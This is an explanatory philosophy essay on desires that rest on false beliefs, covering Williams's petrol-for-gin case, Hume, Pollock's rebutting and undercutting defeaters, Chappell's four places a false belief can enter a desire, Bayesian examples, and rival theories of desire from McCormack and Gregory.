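# Desires That Rest on False Beliefs: Telling a Mistake About Means from a Preference

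## What it means for a desire to rest on a false belief

People want things partly because of what they believe about them, and some of those beliefs are false. A patient wants a pill that does nothing, and a family wants a house without knowing that its foundation is cracked. Desires that depend on a false belief or on ignorance are called misinformed desires. They make it harder to work out what is good for people from what they want or choose, as economists do when they measure welfare and most people do when they buy a present. Ignoring every misinformed desire would discard a lot of useful information about the person, but taking each one at face value could be fatal in some cases.

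The standard example comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, a paper that Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, dates to 1979 and counts among the most influential in ethics. A man wants a gin and tonic, and he has a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Williams considered whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He thought it very odd to say so, but he also saw that if the man does drink it, his desire for gin explains why in just the way that reasons explain any sensible action. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink it, though he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, prefers to say that the word "reason" has two senses, and that the man has a subjective reason, which depends on how things look to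 him, but no objective one. Dealy acknowledges that some philosophers reject this distinction.

Whichever way that dispute goes, an onlooker can treat the man's reaching for the bottle as decent evidence that he values gin, or a drink at the end of the day. Discovering that the bottle contains petrol does not weaken that evidence. Nor does it show that he values petrol, since he believed he was reaching for gin.

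### Intrinsic and instrumental desires

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something only as a means to something else. People often want a thing in both ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. His desire is intrinsic, with an instrumental part. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives a purely instrumental case, in which a woman wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. If she has to cancel the trip and the snow falls anyway, it does her no good.

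Either sort of desire can go wrong through false belief, as David Hume described in the eighteenth century. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he allowed only two senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it may choose means that will not achieve the end. Outside those two cases, he thought, no passion is contrary to reason, and he seriously included a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. Even in the two cases, he held that, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion.

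El Dorado is a good example of the missing object. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, cites the European explorers of the late sixteenth century who wanted to discover a golden kingdom in South America. There was no such kingdom, so nothing they did could have given them what they wanted. Hume's own example is a bit different. He may want a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and once someone convinces him of his mistake, the longing stops. The fruit exists but lacks the delicious taste he expected, so it seems fair to read his "objects which do not exist" broadly, to include qualities that a real thing lacks. To illustrate useless means, he describes actions that a person wills only because he thinks they will bring about some good. The person becomes indifferent to them as soon as he finds out that they won't.

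The petrol case fits either description, as Williams noticed. If we describe the man as wanting to drink what is in this bottle, he has that desire only because of a false belief. If we describe him as wanting to drink gin, nothing is wrong with the desire, and the false belief is about what will satisfy it. How we classify such a case therefore depends largely on how finely we describe what the person wants.

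A desire rests on a false belief when the belief is among the considerations that make the thing look worth having to that person, so that the desire would tend to weaken or disappear without it. A false belief can also cause a desire without being part of the person's grounds for it. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a burglar downstairs may get a fright and want a whisky. The whisky is not a means of dealing with the burglar, and the desire for it may well outlast the discovery that there was no burglar. Compare Joe, a health enthusiast in Dealy's paper, who wants to exercise because he believes that exercise causes good health. If he stops believing this, he loses the desire at once, although one might object that habit could make it linger. On Dealy's account, such derived desires tend to vanish along with the connecting belief, and the belief also helps to make sense of them. "I want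 to be a doctor" makes sense of wanting to go to medical school in a way that "I was brainwashed" does not.

### Evidence of value, or its source

Treating a desire as evidence of value is roughly like treating a thermometer reading as evidence that a room is warm. The reading doesn't make the room warm, and nobody trusts it if the thermometer has been sitting on a radiator. Similarly, people are often fairly good at picking out what is good for them, so what a person wants is probably good for that person, unless something has interfered.

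Many philosophers and economists hold a stronger view, that being well off consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood calls this the desire-fulfillment theory and finds an early version in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that whatever a man desires is what he "for his part calleth good". According to Heathwood, the economist A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, instead thought that welfare lay in states of consciousness and measured it indirectly through desires, using what people would pay. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took the satisfaction of preferences as "constituting rather than merely indicating" well-being. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, makes the same distinction and defends the view that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, provided that the preferences rest on accurate information.

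Misinformed desires pose little difficulty for the evidence view. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Preferences can still be a guide to welfare under the right conditions, and Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out those that Daniel Hausman proposed. The person must have true beliefs about the available options, be a competent judge of what serves her own well-being, and choose with her own well-being in view. Somebody who drinks a beverage without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger knows what she is doing, but she isn't aiming at her own good, so her choice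 is poor evidence of what is good for her.

Preferences may not be good evidence of welfare even when all the conditions hold. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Hersch objects that the same kind of argument would support rival measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, just as well. Both objections concern whether governments should rely on preferences in particular, and neither gives any reason to doubt that a false belief makes a preference worse evidence than it would otherwise be.

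False beliefs are more awkward for people who think that desires make things good, because if wanting a thing gives it value, it is unclear why it should matter that the wanting came from a mistake. Jian reports a similar complaint from Derek Parfit, that it makes little sense to favor desires formed in the light of the facts about a thing while denying that those facts give anyone a reason to want it. One answer, which Jian takes from David Sobel, is that a misinformed desire favors the thing as the person imagines it and so may not show that the person likes the thing as it is. Heathwood instead counts all desires, including misinformed ones, and points out that satisfying the bad ones usually frustrates many others. People who think that desires make things good and accept Sobel's answer still have to sort desires by what they depend on, which is the same sorting the evidence view requires.

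### Two ways for the evidence to fail

Evidence can fail in two ways, and the epistemologist John Pollock gave the standard account of them in the 1970s. Both concern defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion but can be overturned by further information. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. In his example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. Then one learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. The object's appearance no longer supports the conclusion that it is red, but there is still no reason to think it is some other color because, as Pollock remarks, "red objects look red in red light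 too."

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates both kinds of defeater in one story. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon says nothing about swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident, but Herbert's testimony is now weak evidence.

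"She wants it" supports "it is good for her" in the way that "it looks red" supports "it is red". Some philosophers, including Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, think that this is more than an analogy and that to desire a thing just is for it to appear good. A case of Heathwood's illustrates a rebutting defeater. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The allergy is a strong reason to think that eating the pie would be bad for him on the whole, but no reason to think that he is wrong about the taste, which is what attracts him. His desire remains perfectly good evidence that he would enjoy the pie, and that enjoyment has to be weighed against a night in hospital. If the allergy were milder, he might sensibly eat it.

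Suppose a woman wants to spend her holiday in a certain small town only because she believes her grandmother was born there. She then learns that her grandmother was born somewhere else. This discovery is an undercutting defeater. It is no evidence against the town, which may be charming, and she might have a lovely week there. But her wanting to go is no longer a reason to think she would, since her belief about her grandmother would have made her want to go whatever the town was like.

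The famous petrol case is slightly misleading because one discovery has two effects. Learning that the bottle holds petrol removes the man's ground for wanting to drink it, and is also excellent evidence that drinking it would harm him. If the bottle held good white rum instead, his belief that it held gin would be just as false, and his wish for gin would no longer be a reason to think he would like what is in the bottle, but he might still like it very much.

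Defeat can also be partial. Pollock argues in the 2001 paper that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still reduce the support for it. That seems right for desires, which seldom rest on only one belief. If the woman had also seen photographs of the town and liked them, the news about her grandmother would weaken the case for going but not eliminate it.

### One choice, many explanations

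So far the onlooker has known what the man believes. Often the onlooker sees only what he does, and then there is a further difficulty, which the usual model of choice makes plain. In that model a person gives each possible state of the world a probability, and each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over the possible states *s*, of the probability of the state times the utility of taking the action in that state:

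EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The person picks the action with the highest total. Real people do this imperfectly at best, but it is hard to deny that their actions depend, as in the formula, on their beliefs and wants together.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, describes a lottery ticket that costs one dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. The expected winnings are $1,000, so the ticket is well worth buying even though it will almost certainly lose. If the prize were only $100,000, the expected winnings would be ten cents, yet people still buy such tickets. One buyer may mistakenly think the chance is one in 50,000, which would make the ticket worth two dollars. Another may make no mistake about the odds and buy the ticket because holding it until Saturday is a dollar's worth of fun.

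The man with the bottle can be treated in the same way. Let leaving the bottle alone have a utility of 0 and drinking gin a utility of 10. Here are three men, with invented numbers, who all drink:

| | Probability that it is gin | Utility of drinking petrol | Expected utility of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and mistaken | 0.95 | −100 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Unsure and unworried | 0.50 | −5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |
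| Fairly sure that it is petrol, and likes petrol | 0.05 | +1 | 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 |

All three totals are above zero, so the model predicts the same action from each man. Someone who saw only the drinking could not tell the men apart, and would badly misjudge at least one of them by assuming that all three were well informed. The man in the middle row is hard to interpret even when his numbers are known. His −5 might reflect an odd indifference to being poisoned, but more likely it reflects a second false belief, that petrol does a person little harm. In that case, what looks like a preference is partly a mistake about the effects of petrol.

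Even when an onlooker finds out what a person believed, and that it was false, it can still be unclear what would be good for that person. In the confident man's case, the onlooker should clearly take away the bottle and pour him a gin. It is much less clear what anyone should have offered the men who went looking for El Dorado. Perhaps gold from anywhere would have satisfied them, but if they wanted to be the ones who found the place, it is hard to say what, if anything, would have served instead.

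## Finding where the false belief enters the desire

What anyone should have offered the men who searched for El Dorado depends on where the false belief entered their desire. A false belief can enter a desire at four places, and for each one an onlooker can ask the person a question or try to answer it on their behalf.

| Where the false belief comes in | Question | Answer that points there |
|---|---|---|
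| What the thing will bring about | Would you still want it if it did not lead to X? | No |
| Which object answers to the desire | Would another one do? | Yes, one that really fits the description |
| The features for which the person wants the thing in itself | Would you want it without feature F? | No, and a substitute would not do either |
| Only how the desire began | Did the desire survive the correction? | Yes |

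The sorting draws on *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a short piece by the philosopher Richard Chappell about the ways a desire can depend on what the person expects of its object. Chappell was responding to Peter Railton, who thinks desires contain such expectations and weaken when experience falls short of them.

### Four everyday cases

Nadia wants to hire a maths tutor for her daughter because she believes that a certain school selects pupils by a maths test. The school actually uses a lottery. When asked whether she would still want the tutor if tutoring made no difference to admission, Nadia says certainly not, since her daughter is already good at maths and hates extra lessons. So her desire for a tutor was instrumental, and she was mistaken about what tutoring would achieve. The mistake doesn't undermine her wish for a place at the school, so she should enter the lottery. If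 she wants the place only for the sake of university later, that wish is instrumental too, and we can ask whether she would still want the place if it made no difference to university.

Ruth is clearing her late parents' flat with her brother. She asks him for the bundle of letters in the blue tin, believing they are the ones their parents wrote to each other before they married. The blue tin actually holds a solicitor's letters, and the love letters are in a biscuit tin under the bed. Ruth knows she wants the love letters and no others would do, and her only mistake is about which bundle they are.

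Nadia would also say that a substitute would do if it could get her daughter into the school. As Chappell remarks, mere means are replaceable. It therefore helps to ask about means first, and then about what the person has got wrong. Nadia is right that the tutor is a competent maths teacher, but he can't get her daughter into the school, whereas Ruth is mistaken about what her bundle is.

Daniel wants to be closer friends with a colleague, Marcus, whom he believes to be trustworthy. He isn't hoping to get anything out of it. But Marcus has been repeating Daniel's confidences all over the office. Daniel says that another trustworthy colleague wouldn't do instead, because it is Marcus he likes, and that he wouldn't want the friendship if Marcus were not trustworthy. The false belief is about a feature that made Daniel want the friendship for its own sake, and there is no obvious other way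 to give him what he wanted.

Chappell distinguishes two versions of such a desire. Daniel may want Marcus to be both his friend and trustworthy, in which case the facts thwart his desire. Or he may want the friendship only on condition that Marcus is trustworthy, in which case the facts cancel the desire. Another of Chappell's posts, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), credits Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley with the idea that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated when their condition fails. A child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas loses nothing, at least in that respect, if Santa doesn't exist. The difference matters to anyone who wants to compensate Daniel, because a cancelled desire leaves nothing to make up for. His reaction to the news might show which desire he had, although anyone would be upset to learn that a friend had been gossiping about them.

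The question about features can also pick out too many desires. Heathwood's man, who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries, would probably say that he wouldn't want the pie if it weren't safe to eat, but safety isn't what attracted him to it. Almost anybody would give up almost anything if the side effects were bad enough, so F has to be one of the thing's attractions, and ignorance of a drawback should be treated separately.

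Even a feature that really attracts someone may not be part of what they want. In the comments under the 2009 post, Chappell and a reader discuss someone who eats a peach believing it will be the last for months, then learns days later that peaches are plentiful. Had the person known this, they might not have wanted the peach so much. Chappell thinks the person still got what they wanted, because scarcity only helped cause the desire. The reader thinks the person may have wanted the peach *as* the last one for a while, and so got the peach but not what they wanted from it. Either description seems possible, depending on the person. Asking them afterwards "did you get what you wanted?" is probably the best way to tell which one fits.

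Ingrid took up beekeeping because she had read that local honey would cure her hay fever. It didn't, and she accepted that it never would. Six years later, she has five hives and still wants to keep bees. The false belief explains how she started but doesn't affect whether she wants to continue. Dealy holds that derived desires tend to vanish along with the connecting belief. If so, a desire that has lasted six years without that belief presumably has some other support. Chappell describes an aversion with a similar history. Someone gets a painful brain-freeze from every ice cream, comes to dislike ice cream, and still dislikes it after learning how to avoid the brain-freeze.

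The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder offer one explanation of how this happens. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they hold that the brain's reward system creates new intrinsic desires for things that people try and find rewarding, such as an unfamiliar food. Ingrid may have come to love bees by keeping them.

An onlooker should still check that a desire survived, rather than a habit. In *Desire and Meaning in Life*, Arpaly describes Travis, who turns left at a certain junction to get to work, and does so out of habit even when he knows he needs to go right. He curses when he notices. Travis has no desire to turn left, and if Ingrid looked after her hives out of the same kind of habit, her six years of doing so would be very little evidence of a desire.

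### How finely to describe the desire

Ruth's brother can work out which letters she means, but an onlooker with less to go on has to decide how specifically to describe what a person wants, and that decision can settle whether the desire is misinformed. Jian shows this with the example of somebody who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin, adding a real glass of gin nearby that the person hasn't noticed. The glasses and the false belief stay the same, but the desire can be described in three ways. If the person wants this very glass of gin, nothing can satisfy the desire, because the glass contains petrol. If the person wants a glass of gin that is within reach, the desire may still be satisfied by luck, since there happens to be one. If any glass of gin would do, the desire isn't misinformed, because it doesn't presuppose anything about the liquid on the table.

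A good way for an onlooker to find the right description of a desire is to ask whether another object would do, and to keep widening the question, from the next glass to one from the pub down the road to a vodka and tonic. Most people who reach for gin would happily take the next glass, so in ordinary life the petrol case is nearly always a mistake about which object would satisfy the desire. But some desires are more specific, and Jian points out that someone can plan an ideal wedding down to the last detail and want exactly that wedding for its own sake. Very general desires can also be misinformed. If a plant disease wiped out juniper, which gives gin its flavor, even a desire for any gin at all would rest on the false belief that some was still available.

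People may not have settled on a description of what they want before anyone asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Presumably she wants to drink a cup soon, and would not be content to own one or to drink one someday. But she might still protest that she hadn't got what she wanted if the tea was stale or laced with arsenic, or if a robber brought it. Nora probably had no view about robbers when she first wanted tea. She may be partly deciding what she wants as she answers far-fetched questions, so those answers deserve less weight than her answers about the next cup along.

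How to describe a desire may also depend on the purpose of the description. In *theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell imagines being tempted by a plastic apple that looks real. In the everyday sense, he obviously wants to eat it. But if someone's desires are being listed to find out what would be good for them, "eat that object" does not belong on the list.

The same questions distinguish explorers who might have sailed on the same ship to find El Dorado. One only wanted to be rich. He was wrong about means, and would have accepted a decent mine instead. Another might have wanted to find some splendid unknown city, and would have been satisfied with a different one if it existed. A third wanted to discover El Dorado itself. Asking him about its features reveals no mistake because, as Jian says, the explorers may have known very well what finding the place would be like, and would have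 loved it. His only mistake was to think that El Dorado existed. Jian uses cases like his to develop an account of misinformed desires as defective because they are so likely to fail. Correcting the third explorer's belief would have saved him the voyage without giving him anything else to look for.

### Wanting something as an instance, or as a sign

Some desires are for things a person wants neither as a means nor for their own sake. Arpaly's example is wanting to avoid the flu as part of wanting to be healthy. Being free of flu is part of the health the person wants, not an earlier cause of it. Arpaly and Schroeder call this a realizer desire, a desire for something as an instance of an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of someone who wants to resist the urge to yell at a drunken reveler outside. Keeping quiet is a means if the person is worried about rocks coming through the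 window, but if the person wants to be civil and tolerant, it is a way of being so.

Realizer desires are easy to mistake for intrinsic ones. Suppose Paul wants to take a bottle of wine to his new neighbors' dinner. Asked whether he would still want to if it led to nothing, he honestly says yes, since he isn't after thanks or a return invitation. An onlooker might conclude that he wants to give wine for its own sake. But Paul wants to give it because he believes it is courteous, which the onlooker could discover by asking, "Would you still want to if it weren't courteous?" His belief is false, because his neighbors are strict teetotalers who would find the gift insulting. His aim is as sound as Nadia's, and flowers would probably be courteous. However, no amount of evidence about the effects of wine would correct him, because he is wrong about what counts as courtesy in that house.

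Sometimes the only way to tell an instance of an end from the end itself is to change the circumstances until the person would have to choose between them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from slave-catchers. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that Huck intrinsically wants people to treat everyone with respect, and that saving Jim is an instance of this. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece mentions another possibility, that Huck intrinsically wants never to turn in a friend. Either desire would lead him to protect Jim, but the two would lead him to act differently if a friend were about to do something dreadful that the authorities could prevent.

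People also want things as signs. Dealy describes Tom, who has texted his crush Judy to ask whether she is into him and badly wants a "yes". The "yes" would be evidence that she likes him, but it would not cause her to like him or be an instance of her liking him. Tom too would pass the question about means, so we should ask him whether he would still want the message if it were not evidence of her feelings. He would not value a "yes" sent by a friend who had borrowed her phone.

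A single desire can be any of these. Heathwood mentions a father who wants to see A's on his son's report card, and says that getting them seems good for the father even though his desire may be merely instrumental. Perhaps he wants the A's to get his son into university, or as a sign that the boy is learning, or because he regards good grades as part of doing well. If the school gives everybody A's, they are no longer a sign that the boy is learning. They may still help him get into university, if the university doesn't know, and whether they still count as part of doing well depends on what the father thinks doing well is.

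### Mixed desires, and means that become ends

Someone who wants a thing both for itself and as a means, when asked whether they would still want it if it didn't serve as that means, will answer "yes, but less". The next question is how much less. Suppose a man will drive up to 60 minutes to a farm shop, partly because he enjoys the trip and partly because he wrongly believes the eggs are organic. If he learned that they weren't, he would drive up to 40 minutes. He might also say that for organic eggs alone, with no pleasure in the trip, he would drive only 10. These two figures add up to 50, so the other 10 minutes depended on having both attractions together. Correcting the belief shows how much desire is left, which is usually what matters, but there may be no fact about how much each attraction contributed to the original desire.

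Means can also turn into ends. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), wrote that there is originally nothing more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering pebbles", because its worth lies in what it buys. Yet many people come to want money for itself. Mill noticed that people often want to have money more than to spend it, and that this desire keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. That growth suggests to an onlooker that money has become an end, because a desire for a mere means should shrink along with the desire for the end.

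A desire can outlast the false belief that started it and still rest on another one. Harold started saving at 25 because he was convinced the government would abolish the state pension. He is now 70, draws his pension every month, and saves harder than ever. If he says he would want the money even if he never needed it, his old mistake seems to be only part of the desire's history, like Ingrid's mistake about honey. But Mill says that the lover of money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession", and Harold may fit the second description. If he merely thinks that having the money will make him happy, he has replaced a false belief about pensions with one about what it is like to be rich. The question about features might reveal this mistake.

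On one view in psychology, whether an activity is an end in itself is a matter of degree. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) describe a continuum along which a person experiences an activity and its goal as more or less fused. They expect more fusion when the two have often occurred together, when the activity has a unique connection to the goal, when the two seem similar, and when the goal follows the activity quickly. A later review, *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, contrasts this view with approaches that treat certain contents as motivating in themselves, though researchers on both sides largely agree that intrinsic motivation means pursuing an activity as its own end.

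If fusion does come in degrees, some people won't have a yes-or-no answer to the question about means. For example, a woman might feel calm within minutes of starting a run and at no other time. If asked whether she would still want to run if it did not calm her, she would largely be guessing, because she has never had one without the other. A few weeks of running without the calm would be better evidence, if anyone could arrange it.

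### When people misreport what they want

People can also be wrong about desires they have had for years. Arpaly explains this by denying that a desire is an experience. Someone who wants his father to be well still wants it while asleep. People have to infer what they want from signs, such as what pleases or worries them, and they sometimes infer badly. Tonya is excited at the thought of invitations from the popular girls at her school, and concludes that she wants to join in with what they do. In fact she only wants the invitations, because she wants the girls' approval. Zhu thinks he wants to keep his mementos from years of playing Dungeons and Dragons, then loses them and doesn't miss them. He actually wanted to have friends in his life despite being busy.

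Neither Tonya's desire for approval nor Zhu's desire for friendship need rest on a false belief about the world. They are mistaken about which desires they have, so their answers to questions about those desires are unreliable. Tonya would probably say that she would want to go to the party even if it led to nothing else. We would learn more from her face if someone cancelled the party after the invitations had gone out. But behavior can also be misleading. Arpaly mentions a teenager who becomes tongue-tied around the people he most wants to talk to, and so spends his time talking to his second choices.

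In Arpaly's most complex case, David believes that being rich is all he has ever wanted, but when he becomes rich he is bitterly disappointed. He may have imagined that the rich have no worries, which would be a mistake about the life he wanted. He may really have wanted respect from the neighbors who sneered at him as a child, and wrongly thought that money would earn it. Or he may have wanted wealth and understood what it is like, but wrongly thought that nothing else mattered to him, and so never looked for love. In that case his desire for wealth did not rest on a false belief. Before he became rich, David might well have answered every question the same way whichever explanation was true.

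A scientist who spends her life looking for a cure for a disease may want to be useful, to add to human knowledge, to be first, or to be famous. Arpaly says that such desires can be hard to tell apart, even in oneself. About the best question to ask here is "Would another one do?", which in this case means asking whether she would be content for a rival laboratory to find the cure. She might sincerely say yes and then be miserable for months when it happened.

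## Judging how much evidence of value survives

How far to trust a desire that rests on a false belief usually depends on what the belief is about. If it is about means, the desire is no longer evidence that the means is valuable, but it is still evidence that the end is. Nadia's wish for a maths tutor is no longer any reason to think that the family would be better off with one, but her wish for a place at the school is as good evidence of value as it was before. If the false belief is about the features that make a thing attractive, the desire is weaker evidence that the thing itself is valuable. Daniel wants to be closer to Marcus, whom he wrongly thought trustworthy, so his wish is now poor evidence that the friendship would be good for him.

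The rule seems right about ends, though an end may keep its support only for the sacrifice the person expected to make. Suppose a man signs up for an app because he believes it will teach him Finnish in a month of evenings. Neither the app nor anything else can do that. His wish to speak Finnish is still evidence that speaking it would be good for him. But he has shown only that he would give up a month of evenings for it, and learning it takes several years. Nobody can tell from his desire whether Finnish is worth that much to him, and he may well not know himself.

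When someone wants a thing because they wrongly believe it has an attractive feature, their desire is usually still evidence of the feature's value, though not of the thing's. Learning about Marcus gives no reason to doubt how much Daniel values friends he can trust, so anyone choosing a flatmate for Daniel should take trustworthiness into account.

### Putting numbers on the loss

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much a desire is worth before and after a correction. Take the woman who wants to spend her holiday in a certain small town, and call her Clare. A travel agent who knows nothing about her reasons thinks at first that the town is as likely to suit her as not, which is a probability of 0.5. He also supposes that she would want to go with probability 0.8 if the town would suit her and 0.2 if it wouldn't. (All these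 numbers are invented.) When she tells him that she wants to go, the probability that the town would suit her becomes:

P(suits her | she wants it) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Then Clare explains that her grandmother was born there, which the agent happens to know is false. He now thinks that someone with that belief would want to go with probability 0.9, whether or not the town would suit her. The same formula gives 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5, which is the probability he started with, so her desire now gives him no evidence that the town would suit her. If Clare had also looked at photographs, and dull ones might have put her off, he might put the probability of her wanting to go at 0.9 if the town would suit her and 0.6 if it wouldn't. That gives 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6, so a little of the evidence survives.

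The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which was 4 at first and then fell to 1 or to 1.5. Clare's belief about her grandmother made her more likely to want the trip but made her wanting it weaker evidence, just as an alarm that goes off every night is a poor sign of burglars. Undercutting alone never takes the probability below its starting point. If only one town in five suited Clare, the agent's probability would return to 0.2, which reflects what he knew about towns rather than her mistake.

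Now take Joan, who wants to go to the same town for ordinary reasons, so that the agent again reaches 0.8. He then finds that a guidebook gives the town one star. Suppose that the guide gives one star to 10 percent of the towns that suit Joan and to 40 percent of those that don't, a ratio of 1/4. The odds in favor of the town were 4 to 1, and they are now even, so the probability is 0.5. The guidebook is a rebutting defeater, and it has brought Joan to exactly the figure that undercutting produced for Clare. The difference appears when more evidence arrives:

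| What the agent learns next | Clare | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| A friend with the same tastes has been there and recommends it (ratio 4) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| She wants to go much more than he realized (for Joan, ratio 9 in place of 4) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Her two sisters, who share her tastes, want to go for the same sort of reason (for Joan's, ratio 4 each) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

An independent recommendation helps both women equally. But Joan's desire still counts for as much as before, and the guidebook only balances it. If she wants the trip more than the agent thought, or if her sisters have each decided independently to go, the evidence for the trip outweighs the guidebook. Clare's desire counts for nothing, and a stronger one would only show how much she cares about her grandmother. Her relatives heard the same family story, so the agent would learn nothing about the town by asking any number of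 them.

The agent would also need different evidence to restore the lost support in each case. If he learned that the guidebook was describing another town of the same name, the estimate for Joan would go back to 0.8. For Clare, he would have to learn about her reasons, for instance that she had set her heart on the town before anybody mentioned her grandmother.

How Clare came to hold her false belief might also be evidence. Suppose that tourist offices sometimes invent ancestors for visitors, and that offices in dreary towns do it twice as often as those in pleasant ones. Then her believing the story has a ratio of 1/2, her desire adds nothing, and the probability that the town would suit her falls to a third. Discovering the lie both undercuts and rebuts, much as discovering the petrol did. For the same reason, a buyer who finds that the seller lied about a house should think worse of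 the house than a buyer who misread the advertisement.

### Why a false belief spoils the evidence

The agent assumed that Clare's belief would make her want to go whatever the town was like. Why a belief should have that effect depends partly on what a desire is. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (2023), Kael McCormack defends a version of Stampe and Oddie's perceptual theory, on which a desire is an appearance of goodness. On his version, the desire for a thing depends on a representational base, made up of beliefs, perceptions and imaginings about that thing. Someone with no idea what coffee is or tastes like could not want it for its flavor. The base supplies the plain facts, or supposed facts, and a separate capacity picks out what is good in them, much as eyesight picks out objects.

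McCormack's example is a dieter who allows herself one indulgent meal a week and wants an extra-large serving of nachos, which she believes contain far more calories than she needs. The nachos strike her as delicious and indulgent. She isn't drawn to the calories as such, but if the nachos had none, she would be wrong to want them as an indulgence. Her sense of what is good might still be sound. She would be like a good judge of houses who is looking at photographs of the wrong house. Her opinion would be a good guide to the house in the photographs, though not to the one for sale. This is why the rule lets the attractive feature keep its support. The undercutting may also be only partial, since calorie-free nachos might still be as delicious as she thinks.

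Alex Gregory holds a rival theory, that wanting to do something just is believing there is a reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in its favor. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), Gregory describes seeing trailers for two films. *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but the reviews and friends' reports were terrible. *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but everyone said it was fantastic. Gregory had little desire to see the first and made a point of seeing the second. He concludes that desires follow beliefs when beliefs and appearances conflict.

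On the belief theory, a desire is undercut in the same way as any conclusion that loses a premise. Clare believed that she had a reason to visit the town, but she based that belief on something false. The agent can treat her desire like any other opinion with a false premise, which may be right by luck but isn't worth much as testimony.

False beliefs about means are easier to explain on Gregory's theory than on the perceptual one. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory (2018) argues that people arrive at instrumental desires by inference, and that inference does not change how things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Expectations may sometimes affect appearances, so that a vine looks more like a snake after someone mentions snakes. But Gregory points out that being told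 there are no snakes might have the same effect, so the effect can hardly come from reasoning.

McCormack replies that reasoning can change a desire indirectly, by changing its representational base. For example, a woman wants a coffee, remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, imagines the taste of coffee with mint, and no longer wants it. McCormack thinks something similar happens in ordinary seeing. The saplings of one eucalyptus species have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones, so a visitor to the forest sees them as two species. After a friend explains, she sees them as young and old trees of the same species.

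This account seems to fit the coffee well, but it is harder to believe of Nadia's tutor. She may never have found the thought of a tutor appealing, and may have wanted one only because she had worked out that it would help. A defender of the perceptual theory could restrict it to intrinsic desires. Gregory thinks this would seriously weaken the theory, because instrumental desires also make it rational to act, and the restricted theory would not explain why. That weakness would matter less to an onlooker, who can use inference to explain why means lose support and either theory to explain why attractive things do.

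The travel agent's sums treat every desire as inconclusive evidence, like a spouse's car in the driveway, which makes it likely that the spouse is home. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, thinks that some desires are conclusive. A passenger on a long flight has aching legs, wants to stretch them, and knows at once that the relief is a reason to do so. On McCormack's proposal, a desire is either an awareness of value, which guarantees that there is a reason, or an illusion of value, which doesn't. If so, 0.8 would be too low a figure for the passenger herself. It may still be about right for the person in the next seat, who can't tell which sort of desire she has. McCormack accepts that people often can't tell in their own case either, and that a passenger who wrongly believed her desire was an illusion would have to discount it.

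### Desires that outlast the correction

People sometimes accept that they were wrong and still want the thing. McCormack mentions wanting a third coffee before noon while believing that it won't be enjoyable and will cause nausea. Sometimes the same thought makes the desire disappear, and McCormack uses that outcome to illustrate Gregory's theory. The dispute is over which outcome a theory of desire should treat as normal.

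McCormack argues that we aren't very surprised when a craving survives an argument, but would find this odd if desires were beliefs, because we would expect them to change with the evidence. McCormack explains the persistence of cravings by saying that the capacity to pick out value can work independently of what a person believes. A coffee drinker, for example, keeps imagining the taste and the lift out of habit. The capacity may also respond too readily to pleasure, which would explain why bodily appetites are especially stubborn.

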